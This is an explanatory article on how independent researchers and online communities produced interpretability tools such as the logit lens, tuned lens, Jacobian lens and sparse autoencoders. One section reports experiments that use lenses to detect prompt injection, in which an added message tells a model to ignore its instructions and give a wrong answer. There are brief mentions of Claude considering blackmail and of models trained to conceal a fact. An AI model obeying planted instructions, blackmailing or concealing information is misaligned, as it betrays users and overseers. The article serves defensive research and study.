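# Independent researchers and online communities as sources of AI alignment tools

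## Who counts as independent, and what the tools look into

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Much of it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by predicting what comes next. One branch, interpretability, studies the computations inside these models rather than their outputs. Many alignment researchers work at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, and others work at universities. An independent researcher does alignment work outside both, such as a blogger, a volunteer, a scholar on a short fellowship, or an employee of a small non-profit or start-up.

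Some of the field's widely used tools started with independent researchers and online communities. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, posted *interpreting GPT* on the forum LessWrong, describing a way to read a model's half-finished predictions that people now call the logit lens. In the same year volunteers on a chat server founded EleutherAI, whose free models many interpretability experiments still use. EleutherAI itself attributes the dominance of a few companies in large-scale AI to high costs and the need for unusual skills. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes work that depends on frontier models and heavy computing as often difficult for outsiders. Outsiders were still able to contribute because some useful work did not need those resources, and for other work they got the resources from someone else.

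### Four tests of independence

A researcher can be independent in employment, funding, equipment (the computers and the models under study) and ideas. Researchers are often independent in some of these ways but not others.

In the post introducing the logit lens, nostalgebraist mentions no employer or funder and says they had not seen the central observation elsewhere. But the post studies GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained and released, and its accompanying notebook runs on Colab, which Google hosts. Without OpenAI's release, the logit lens would not have appeared when it did. This dependence was mild, since nobody at OpenAI had to approve the work or even know about it.

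EleutherAI's independence is less clear-cut. Its founders wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open, so the idea came from OpenAI although the labour did not. In early 2023 the group became a non-profit institute. It now has 15 staff, but there is still no strong distinction between employees and volunteers on its chat server. EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet* describes the institute's income as a mix of donations and grants. Analytics India Magazine lists several AI companies among the supporters, including Stability AI, Hugging Face and the computing provider CoreWeave, along with a Google programme that lends researchers clusters of more than 1,000 specialised chips free of charge. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article on the group hosted at iiab.live, the journalist Kyle Wiggers asked whether venture-backed sponsors might influence the research. He reported no finding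 on this, but the question is harder to answer for a volunteer group that receives free computing than for a blogger who needs little equipment.

Start-up staff pass the employment test only if it excludes just the employees of frontier laboratories. Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy and Sid Black of EleutherAI founded with Gabriel Alfour, chose to be a for-profit business with venture capital. The investor Nat Friedman backed Conjecture and is also listed as a supporter of EleutherAI. Conjecture researchers Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge wrote *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report on splitting a network's internal state into parts that a person can name. They credited recent results from Anthropic, a frontier laboratory, with motivating the search for such parts. Their equipment was more independent than nostalgebraist's,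 because they used synthetic data and a small language model that they had trained themselves.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) followed up Conjecture's report by applying its method to EleutherAI's Pythia models, with support from several sources. The three lead authors give Gmail addresses, and one of the other two lists no institution. The Long Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, both charitable funders, each supported one author, and MATS, a mentorship programme for new alignment researchers, helped a third. CoreWeave provided EleutherAI with the computers. OpenAI granted credits for its models, and members of its interpretability team discussed the experiments with the authors. No frontier laboratory employed the lead authors, but laboratories contributed to the hypothesis and scoring method and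 supplied part of the equipment.

Mentoring also makes independence harder to judge. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates one component of a network in a more legible form. Two earlier works had proposed the idea without exploring it. Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski, the joint first authors, give addresses at Yale and Columbia. The senior author, Neel Nanda, led interpretability work at Google DeepMind at the time, though the paper lists no affiliation for him. The first authors were outside the laboratories, but a laboratory employee was in a position to shape what they worked on, which may have affected their independence more than a grant would.

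Laboratories also pay outsiders directly. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. This is about a fifth of the fund, which exceeds £27 million. OpenAI says that its money does not influence the selection process. A grantee could choose the research question and work for nobody in the industry, but still receive part of their salary from a company whose products the research may reflect badly on.

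None of these cases strictly passes all four tests, though nostalgebraist comes closest. The origin test is probably the least informative, because almost all scientific work responds to someone else's result. It matters more whether anyone could have stopped the work by refusing a renewal, withdrawing credits or declining to approve a publication. By that standard, the downloaded copy of GPT-2 gave its user more independence than a year of donated computing would have.

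### Origin, validation and adoption

Here, a tool is a method, model, software library or test that people other than its makers reuse. Its history has three stages: origin, when somebody describes or builds it; validation, when somebody checks that it does what its makers claim; and adoption, when others use it. Different people often carry out these stages, and not always in that order, so whether outsiders invented a tool is a separate question from whether they showed that it works.

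Nostalgebraist, who invented the logit lens, did some of the checking, trying it on other models in 2021 and finding that it extracted little from the GPT-Neo family. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, then documented failures on further models and built a repaired version. Their affiliations include EleutherAI, the non-profit FAR AI and three universities. Other groups were already using the original before this version appeared. By 2024 the method had reached teaching material such as *Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024), which credits it to "an anonymous blog post" and repeats the list of its defects.

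Sparse autoencoders were harder to validate. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so outsiders rebuilt the toy-data experiment and released their own version with *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, which also mentions replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. These replications supported the claim about synthetic data, where the experimenters knew the right answer because they had put it there. But people adopted the method before establishing whether it also finds the right answer in real language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) calls the technique "a popular tool" and reports that its quality scores are broadly similar for trained networks and for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. A good score therefore cannot show that the features in trained models are real, though the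 result does not prove that they are spurious.

### From tokens to probabilities

The tools look into transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its largest version turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers, and passes these vectors through 48 layers. In each layer, attention heads bring information into a token's vector from the vectors of earlier tokens, never later ones, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each vector separately.

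Each layer adds to the vector and does not replace it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the vector that reaches layer l, and Fₗ(hₗ) is what the layer computes from it. Researchers call the running total hₗ the residual stream, and they call the numbers a layer produces for a given input its activations. Because each layer's output is added to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus the output of every layer up to that point, and researchers can examine what each layer contributed.

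After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the only tokens were "Paris", with a logit of 2, and "Rome", with a logit of 0, softmax would give Paris 88% and Rome 12%. The model makes a prediction like this at every position in the text, not only at the end. The software writes a longer reply by adding one token at a time and running the model again after each. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the vector of a middle layer.

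Comparing a middle layer with the last one means comparing two sets of probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits it takes to encode outcomes from one distribution with a code designed for another. For example, if the last layer gives Paris and Rome 50% each and a middle layer gives them 90% and 10%, encoding the last layer's outcomes with the middle layer's code takes 0.74 extra bits. Swapping the roles gives 0.53, so KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on the direction of the comparison. This caused a problem in the original logit-lens post. After a reader, Gurkenglas, objected that its KL plots were incomplete, nostalgebraist added plots that used the input as the reference point and conceded that the first picture had been misleading.

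### Changing an activation to see what it does

Reading information from a layer shows that it is present there, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether the model does, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) sets out the procedure. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting the activations at one place in the model with the saved ones. The researcher measures how far the logits move from Rome towards Paris, then repeats the test for every other place of interest in the model. Since the two prompts differ only in the landmark, any effect must come from how the model handles the landmark. Setting the activations to zero, an older technique, would also disturb any information they carry about English grammar or about sentences that state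 a location.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for people without a research background, includes an example of how reading an activation can give a different result from using it. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 activation at "Tower". Yet when the user drags that activation into the same layer of a prompt about the Colosseum, the model's answer changes from Rome to Paris.

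What a patch tests depends on its direction. Copying activations from a correct run into an incorrect one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the replaced activations are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary component C that works only if components A and B both have the right information. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still wrong, so a researcher who patched only in that direction would miss A. Corrupting A in a correct run, however, breaks the answer. If C needs only one of A and B, restoring either one fixes the answer, but corrupting just one changes nothing. Real models contain this kind of redundancy, with some attention heads compensating when others fail.

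Results also depend on seemingly minor choices of method. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring the effect could lead to different interpretations. No patching experiment supports conclusions about prompts unlike the ones it used.

### Open weights and closed interfaces

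All of this requires access to the model's internals. Anyone can download the parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model, such as GPT-2, Pythia or Llama, run the model and overwrite any number in it. The developer of an API-only model keeps the parameters on its own servers, and customers send text through a programming interface and receive text back, sometimes with probabilities. Neither the logit lens nor activation patching can work through such an interface.

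Closed access can limit research even when the closed model is not the object of study. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-4 to write a description of each feature and a second OpenAI model to predict, from that description, when the feature would be active. Scoring the predictions required the second model's token probabilities. They note in a footnote that OpenAI's public interface returned these for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4, so they used the weaker model for this step.

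Researchers still need computers to run open-weight models, and large models need expensive ones. Shared services meet part of this need. PatchLens sends its requests to the National Deep Inference Fabric, which runs open-weight models on remote machines and lets users read and change the models' activations. The equipment test therefore has two parts, because a researcher can have full access to a model's parameters while depending on someone else's hardware.

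### Five candidate explanations

The cases so far are all successes, so they are not enough to establish why outsiders succeeded. People whose forum posts led nowhere also had open models and free software. Five explanations are plausible, and all five could be true.

Open weights may explain some of what outsiders have done, but not all of it. These researchers looked inside only language models that they could download or had trained themselves, but the people who probe commercial chatbots for weaknesses work without access to the weights.

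Perhaps the problems show up in small models. A typical training run for Cunningham and colleagues took under an hour on a single A40 graphics processor, and Belrose and colleagues could train a full set of their lenses in under an hour on a machine with eight A40s. OpenAI concedes that the laboratories have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research. However, a finding about a model with 70 million parameters may not generalise to one thousands of times larger.

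Shared software may also have made it easier to start this research. With libraries such as TransformerLens and NNsight, newcomers don't have to write their own code to access a model's internals, although Lincroft and colleagues point out that both libraries still require familiarity with how programmers build language models.

Small grants and mentoring could matter more than any of this. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues gave thirteen philosophy graduate students a logit-lens tutorial and remote access to an 8-billion-parameter model. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in their own prompts, but then struggled to design an experiment to test whether it was general. One could not see how to draw "firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior". Access to the model helped them find anecdotes, but they lacked roughly the help that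 a good supervisor provides.

The last possible advantage is fast public posting. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge called their results preliminary and incomplete, but published them so that others could build on them in parallel. Cunningham and colleagues built on them, and name that report as the motivation for their paper. If speed was the advantage, some forum results should also have spread before anyone had checked them.

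## The logit lens and the tuned lens

GPT-2 uses one matrix to turn each input token into a vector, and the transpose of that matrix, called the unembedding, to turn the final vector into a prediction of the next token. The vectors at both ends of the network can therefore be read as tokens. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the output step to the vector from each layer to see whether the vectors in between could be read the same way, and most of the results made sense.

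The logit lens needs no training or labelled examples. Anyone with a copy of the model can apply it with one extra matrix multiplication per layer. At the time, most work on the internals of transformers dealt with attention, or which earlier tokens a layer draws on. The logit lens shows the prediction after each layer, but not how the layer produced it.

### What the plots showed

The main test passage in *interpreting GPT* came from the abstract of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which GPT-2 had not seen in training because the paper is newer than the model. For each token, nostalgebraist plotted a column of cells showing the highest-scoring next token at every second layer. After "GPT-3, an", the early candidates included "enormous" and "massive". After "GPT-3, an aut", the top candidate at some layers was "oreceptor", which completes a real word, but at later layers it was the correct "oregressive".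 The plot also showed wrong predictions forming. After "model with 175", where the abstract has "billion", the early candidate was "million" and the final one was a comma.

The decoded predictions were usually nonsense in the first few layers, then words of the right part of speech or register, then better candidates, though some of these phases were sometimes missing. By the middle of the network, the model's final top prediction was usually already near the top of the ranking, and the later layers mostly reordered the leading candidates.

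The input became hard to recognise after a single layer, whereas nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from input to output across the layers. By KL divergence, the first layer's output was already closer to the final prediction, 47 layers later, than to the input token. The jump looked smaller in a second set of plots, prompted by commenters, where some input tokens still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257 tokens. One reader thought the jump unsurprising because a single word is a poor basis for predicting the next, and the first layer brings in all the preceding text at once. Consistent with this explanation, Belrose and colleagues later found that deleting a single layer from a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model did serious damage only when it was the first layer.

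The strangest example in *interpreting GPT* was a prompt that included the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it, stopping just before the second "plasma". GPT-2 predicted the word correctly, but the lens showed it only in the last layers, even though the model could have found it by continuing the repetition. Information about "plasma" must have been present all along in some form that the lens did not display. Where the word first appeared, its token kept an unusually high rank through the layers, and nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them. The post also gives a counterexample, since "G" and "PT" were not well preserved where they first appeared in the other passage.

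All of this rests on plots of a few chosen passages, with no averages over a large body of text. A commenter later pointed out that *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, a paper from a few months earlier, had used essentially the same technique on a different kind of language model. Later writers still credit the forum post, and Goswami and Bompilwar call it the first attempt to interpret a GPT-like model's internal workings. Given the earlier paper, being first can't fully explain the post's influence.

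### Why a middle layer is readable at all

The model's actual logits depend on the vector at layer l plus the outputs of all the remaining layers, up to the last layer L:

logits = LayerNorm(hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ) + … + F_L(h_L)) W_U

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, and LayerNorm rescales a vector to a standard average and size. The logit lens leaves out everything the remaining layers would have added:

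LogitLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm(hₗ) W_U

Softmax then turns the result into probabilities. This works as long as the middle layers and the last layer use the same directions for the same words.

A simple example has a stream with two dimensions, a vocabulary of three words and no rescaling. The unembedding gives "Paris" the direction (1, 0), "Rome" the direction (0, 1) and "Madrid" the direction (−1, 0). To get a word's logit, the lens multiplies the word's direction by the stream vector entry by entry and adds the results. If a middle layer holds the vector (2, 1) after "The Louvre is in", the logits are 2 for Paris, 1 for Rome and −2 for Madrid, which the lens converts to probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%.

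Now suppose that this layer stores everything rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise, and that a later layer turns it back before the output. The middle vector becomes (−1, 2). The model's answer stays the same, because no information has been lost, but the lens gives Rome 71%, Madrid 26% and Paris less than 4%. A researcher could not tell from the reading that it was wrong. Nostalgebraist raised this possibility in *interpreting GPT*, noting that a model could do exactly what GPT-2 does while rotating its vectors at every layer, and that the lens would then fail.

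The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 probably does not do this. The first is the residual connection. Layers only add to the stream, so a layer that outputs zeros leaves the vector unchanged. To turn (2, 1) into (−1, 2), a layer would have to output (−3, 1), which is longer than the vector it received. The second is weight decay, a penalty on the squares of a network's weights that training usually includes. If the size of a change is proportional to the size of the weights that produce it, one change of size 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while ten changes of size 0.1 incur a total penalty of only 0.1. Training therefore favours many small steps in a shared set of directions. Both reasons concern what networks learn easily, and neither guarantees that every network will learn it.

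Belrose and colleagues later found some support for the idea of small steps. In the same Pythia model, at least 95% of the updates at every layer pointed in a direction that reduced prediction error. The agreement was weak for any single update, but far stronger than chance would produce.

### Models on which the reading fails

In 2021, after the logit lens had extracted little from EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models, nostalgebraist tried passing the middle vector through the last layer before the unembedding. This helped only partly. Even with this change, Belrose and colleagues found nothing interpretable in the largest GPT-Neo model before layer 21.

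The lens failed in a different way on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and the smallest of Meta's OPT models. In more than half of the layers, the top token was often the input token itself. A researcher used to seeing predictions in GPT-2's plots would misread these plots, because they mostly show information about the input.

The logit lens can be biased even where its readings look sensible. To measure the bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many positions, once for the lens and once for the final layer, and calculated the KL divergence between the two averages. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo. By comparison, it was 0.0068 bits between Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

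A bias that large undermines the most natural reading of the plots, that the model is revising its predictions as it processes the text. If the lens always gives some words too little probability at layer 10, their probability will predictably rise by the last layer, whatever the text is. A rational reasoner's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction, so some of the apparent revision comes from the lens.

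Belrose and colleagues traced the logit lens's errors to two sources. First, later layers may add roughly the same amount to every vector, and the logit lens omits this constant because it skips those layers. Second, the directions the model uses to represent information change with depth. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, for example, layer 4 introduces two dimensions with values so large that they dominate the statistics of the residual stream. Even without those two dimensions, layers become steadily less alike the further apart they are.

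### One trained correction per layer

The tuned lens corrects for both. It applies a matrix Aₗ and a constant vector bₗ, fitted separately for each layer, before the ordinary reading:

TunedLensₗ(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

In the rotated example, A makes a quarter turn clockwise, which maps (−1, 2) back to (2, 1) and returns Paris to 72%. If the later layers also add (1, −1) to every vector regardless of the text, the logit lens leaves that out too, but setting b to (1, −1) adds it. The corrected vector is then (3, 0), and Paris rises to 95%, matching the model's actual output.

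Belrose and colleagues trained only A and b, keeping the language model frozen. They started from a correction that changes nothing, so the tuned lens was initially identical to the logit lens. Over 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, they minimised the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and those of the model's last layer. They used the model's own output as the target, including its mistakes, rather than the word that actually came next, so that training would not push the correction to learn facts about language that the model had not learned.

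Reusing the existing unembedding also reduced the number of parameters to train. For a model the size of GPT-2, each matrix A has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million, while training a separate output matrix for each layer would require about 80 million per layer.

A member of Meta's OPT team helped the researchers train a lens on OPT's validation text, which Meta had not released. They also thank nostalgebraist for discussions that led to the paper. Din and colleagues published a fairly similar method at about the same time, so a fix of this kind would probably have appeared without EleutherAI. EleutherAI and its partners added a library, tuned-lens, with finished lenses for the most commonly used models, so most users don't have to train their own.

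### Tests of the repaired lens

Belrose and colleagues tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters. They compared the lenses by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens left to choose from after a prediction. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every case, and its results varied less between separately trained models. On GPT-Neo, it also removed most of the bias.

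A lens trained on one model often works on models made by training that one further. The group applied a lens trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B to Vicuna, a chatbot that other developers had made by training LLaMA further. On ordinary text, the LLaMA lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained on Vicuna, and on a set of conversations the two lenses did not differ significantly. A researcher without much computing power can therefore often reuse somebody else's lens on a new chatbot.

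Lower perplexity shows that the lens's readings resemble the model's output, but not that the lens relies on the same information as the model. To test this, Belrose and colleagues removed directions in the stream by setting them to their average value, and searched for those whose removal changed the lens's reading most. They then removed the same directions from the model's own vectors and measured how much its output changed. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. In another test, on a Pythia model less than half that size, they swapped in values from another text and checked whether the lens and the model shifted towards the same words. The tuned lens agreed with the model somewhat better than the logit lens did at every layer. This causal evidence comes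 from much smaller models than the perplexity results.

The group also tried using the lenses to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a model's input. They gave Pythia 12B nine standard question sets, with and without an added message telling it to ignore its other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded how the probabilities of the possible answers changed from layer to layer. They then used two standard outlier detectors, fitted only to normal prompts, to pick out the attacked ones. The table below shows the better detector's score for each lens. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The baseline uses no lens and measures how far the middle-layer vector lies from its normal range.

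| Question set | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline without a lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens detects the attack perfectly on five of the nine datasets, mostly ones where the attack succeeded almost completely. On SciQ, where the attack lowered the model's accuracy only from 95.5% to 62.6%, the tuned lens does worse than the logit lens. The sequence of predictions clearly carries information about the attack, but the baseline matches or beats the tuned lens on eight of the nine datasets, so someone who only wanted to detect the attack would have little reason to build a lens. All the attacks used the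 same wording, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the method would detect a different attack.

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to show that, when a prompt contains wrong worked examples, middle layers are often less affected by them than the final output is. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to extend this finding to BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On one question set, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer. Belrose's team also used 143 copies of Pythia 12B saved during training to compare how many layers the model needed to settle on an answer with how late in training it had learned that answer. With the tuned lens, the two were positively correlated on all eleven question sets, and more strongly than with the logit lens on eight. The correlation was negative on two sets with the logit lens.

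### What a next-token reading leaves out

Both lenses translate a layer's activations into scores for single tokens, but a layer may hold much that no single token expresses. Nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" for this reason, expecting the activations to contain other information that these scores would not reveal. With the "plasma" prompt, for example, the logit lens showed no sign of the word in most layers, although the model must have kept it somewhere to copy it.

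If the right answer shows up at a layer, that layer represents it along a direction the output step can use, but a separately trained classifier might still find an answer that doesn't show up (Kongmanee, 2025, *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*). Jaturong Kongmanee, who signs as an independent researcher in Toronto, applied the lens to a 12-layer GPT-2 answering questions from several documents at once. When the relevant document was in the middle, the correct token first appeared at about the same depth as when the document came first or last, but it took more layers to become final. The results are preliminary and the model is old, but the work shows that one person without an institution could still use the method five years after the post, and that it still suits questions about when a prediction forms.

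Some researchers have tried to get richer answers by changing the lens's output. Goswami and Bompilwar describe Patchscopes, which inserts a middle-layer vector into a second prompt and lets a model continue in ordinary text. In their example, the continuation shows that the layer 4 vector already represents "UK" as a country. When the output makes no sense, it is hard to tell whether the problem is in the model under study, the model writing the continuation or the second prompt. Diffusion Lens applies the idea to image generators, producing a picture from each layer of the component that processes the text. Common animals such as kangaroos appear in pictures from early layers, while the dik-dik, a small antelope, appears only in those from later layers.

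### Can a trained lens read too much?

Because A and b are trained to predict the model's output, they may supply part of the answer themselves, a problem the logit lens avoids. Suppose nine in ten prompts in the three-word example end in Paris. At a layer where the model has not yet processed the landmark, training would still produce a b that favours Paris, because that lowers the average KL divergence. The tuned lens would then show an early prediction of Paris that the model had not made.

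Belrose and colleagues replied that an affine map is too simple to compute much, that the lens is trained to match the model's own output, and that their causal tests found no direction that only the lens used. Training on the model's output stops the lens from learning things the model never computes, but it doesn't stop the lens from predicting at an early layer what the model computes only at a late one.

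*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, gives evidence that the tuned lens can skip intermediate steps that a researcher would want to see. The researchers compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. One prompt required the model to think of Mars in order to answer "red". The logit lens showed meaningless fragments below layer 58, then Mars and then red in the upper layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards and listed Mars only at lower ranks. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b alone, which is the same for every input.

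Gurnee and colleagues therefore find the tuned lens less useful than the logit lens for inspecting hidden steps. Their tests check whether a lens finds a known intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, which penalises any lens that anticipates the answer. The tuned lens remained the best predictor of the model's final output at every depth, as it was trained to be. It may still be the better choice for measuring how early the output becomes predictable, though probably not for finding unspoken reasoning. The comparison covers only Claude models, so it doesn't settle which lens to use on BLOOM or GPT-Neo, where the logit lens fails so badly that it prompted the development of the tuned lens.

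### Anthropic's version of the lens

The main purpose of the Anthropic paper is to argue that language models keep a small set of internal representations that they can report and reason with. Its instrument, the Jacobian lens, builds directly on the 2020 post. Gurnee and colleagues call it a refinement of the logit lens, and credit the tuned lens with the idea of one linear map per layer. They obtain the map differently, by measuring how small changes to a middle vector affect the model's final vectors:

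Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

JacobianLens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

The fraction in the first line is a matrix of slopes, which record how much each entry of the final vector changes when one entry of the middle vector changes slightly. J averages these slopes over the current position, all later positions and a thousand short texts, so it captures what a vector generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the result is the logit lens. In the rotated example, J would be the same clockwise quarter turn as A, but J is computed without any reward for guessing the answer early.

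On the Mars prompt, this lens showed "color" first, then "Mars", then "red". It recovered more of the known intermediate words than either of the other lenses on all six test sets, though its margin over the logit lens was modest on two of them. On prompts that need several steps, removing the directions it identified changed the model's output about twice as much as removing those from the other lenses. It needed as few as ten texts to outperform both. It was the worst of the three at predicting the final output, which the paper presents as an advantage.

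Like the earlier lenses, the Jacobian lens can show only single tokens. When Claude considered blackmail, the lens showed only "black", the first token of the word. For words of more than one token, Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that averages the model's activations just before each of about 12,700 words would appear, but they report that it shares some of the tuned lens's faults. In about the first third of the network, even the Jacobian lens returns mostly noise, and they do not know whether the model or the method is responsible.

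Only Anthropic could run these experiments on Claude, since nobody else has its weights. But the company released the code, and Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability, hosts the lens for open models, so outsiders can use it as they used the original logit lens. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanatory article, reproduces a small example on an open model. The original logit lens is also still in use. Gurnee and colleagues call it "quite useful in practice", and researchers on fellowships have applied it to models trained to conceal a fact. LessWrong's list of posts that link to the forum post that introduced it runs to July 2026, although a link doesn't prove that the writer used the method.

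Anthropic also published invited responses to the paper in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), including one by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Nanda reports replicating the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He agrees that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens both work and that the Jacobian lens is better. He expects it to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses when auditors investigate odd behaviour in a model. He also expects many false positives, and would not be surprised if it did not help in a given investigation.

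## Sparse autoencoders from a forum report to the laboratories

The lenses describe an activation only in tokens from the model's own vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, instead learns a new dictionary of directions, called features, from a large sample of activations. A person or another model then works out what each feature stands for. One feature might respond to Arabic script, another to apostrophes in words like "don't".

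In language models, a neuron, one of the separate numbers in a layer's output, rarely corresponds to one thing, so the simpler approach of examining neurons directly does not work well. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model at Anthropic that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

### More features than dimensions

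One explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to check. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and rebuild all five. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When the features were zero most of the time, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions.

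When features overlap, activating one looks like slightly activating its neighbours. But features that are rarely active together rarely interfere, and a nonlinear step can remove small amounts of interference. Here that step was the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Networks without it represented only the most important features, however sparse the data. In another experiment, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, so only 20 would fit. When the features were sparse enough, the network represented more than 40. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would apply to real networks.

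If real networks use superposition, many standard tools cannot separate the features. Conjecture noted in its 2022 interim report that many of the best-known methods find at most as many directions as there are dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, looks for the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Suppose three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane, and are active one at a time, equally often and equally strongly. The data then vary by the same amount in every direction, so PCA cannot single out any pair of axes, and no pair can line up with all three features. If one axis lies along the first feature, the other two both show up on it as negative values, and rotating the axes only changes which features get mixed.

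Elhage and colleagues wanted to undo superposition for safety reasons. A complete list of a model's features would help researchers rule out certain computations, for instance by showing that features representing deception play no part in some behaviour. The group described three ways to get such a list: training models without superposition, recovering the features of an ordinary model after training, or combining the two. The second approach requires an overcomplete dictionary, meaning one with more entries than the layer has dimensions.

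### Rebuilding an activation from a few parts

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, an activation vector x first becomes a list of feature strengths c, and a sum of dictionary directions then rebuilds it:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = Σⱼ cⱼfⱼ

Each row of the matrix M is one dictionary direction fⱼ, with length 1. Multiplying x by M measures how far x points along each direction, and the trained constants b can shift these values down so that ReLU removes weak responses. The reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

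L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant α that the researcher chooses. A larger α makes the autoencoder use fewer features at a time, which usually worsens the reconstruction.

The three features 120 degrees apart make a small example. Their directions are

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

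In this example, the autoencoder has already learned these directions and b is zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the input is 2f₁ = (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving the code (2, 0, 0), and the autoencoder rebuilds the input exactly.

If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the input is f₁ + f₂ = (0.5, 0.87). The products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The autoencoder identifies the right features but rebuilds the input at half its size, because f₁ and f₂ point partly against each other. If all three are active with strength 1, the vectors cancel to (0, 0) and the autoencoder detects nothing. Two numbers can therefore carry three features only if few are active at once. With hundreds of dimensions, features can be much closer to perpendicular,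 so several can be active before interference becomes this severe.

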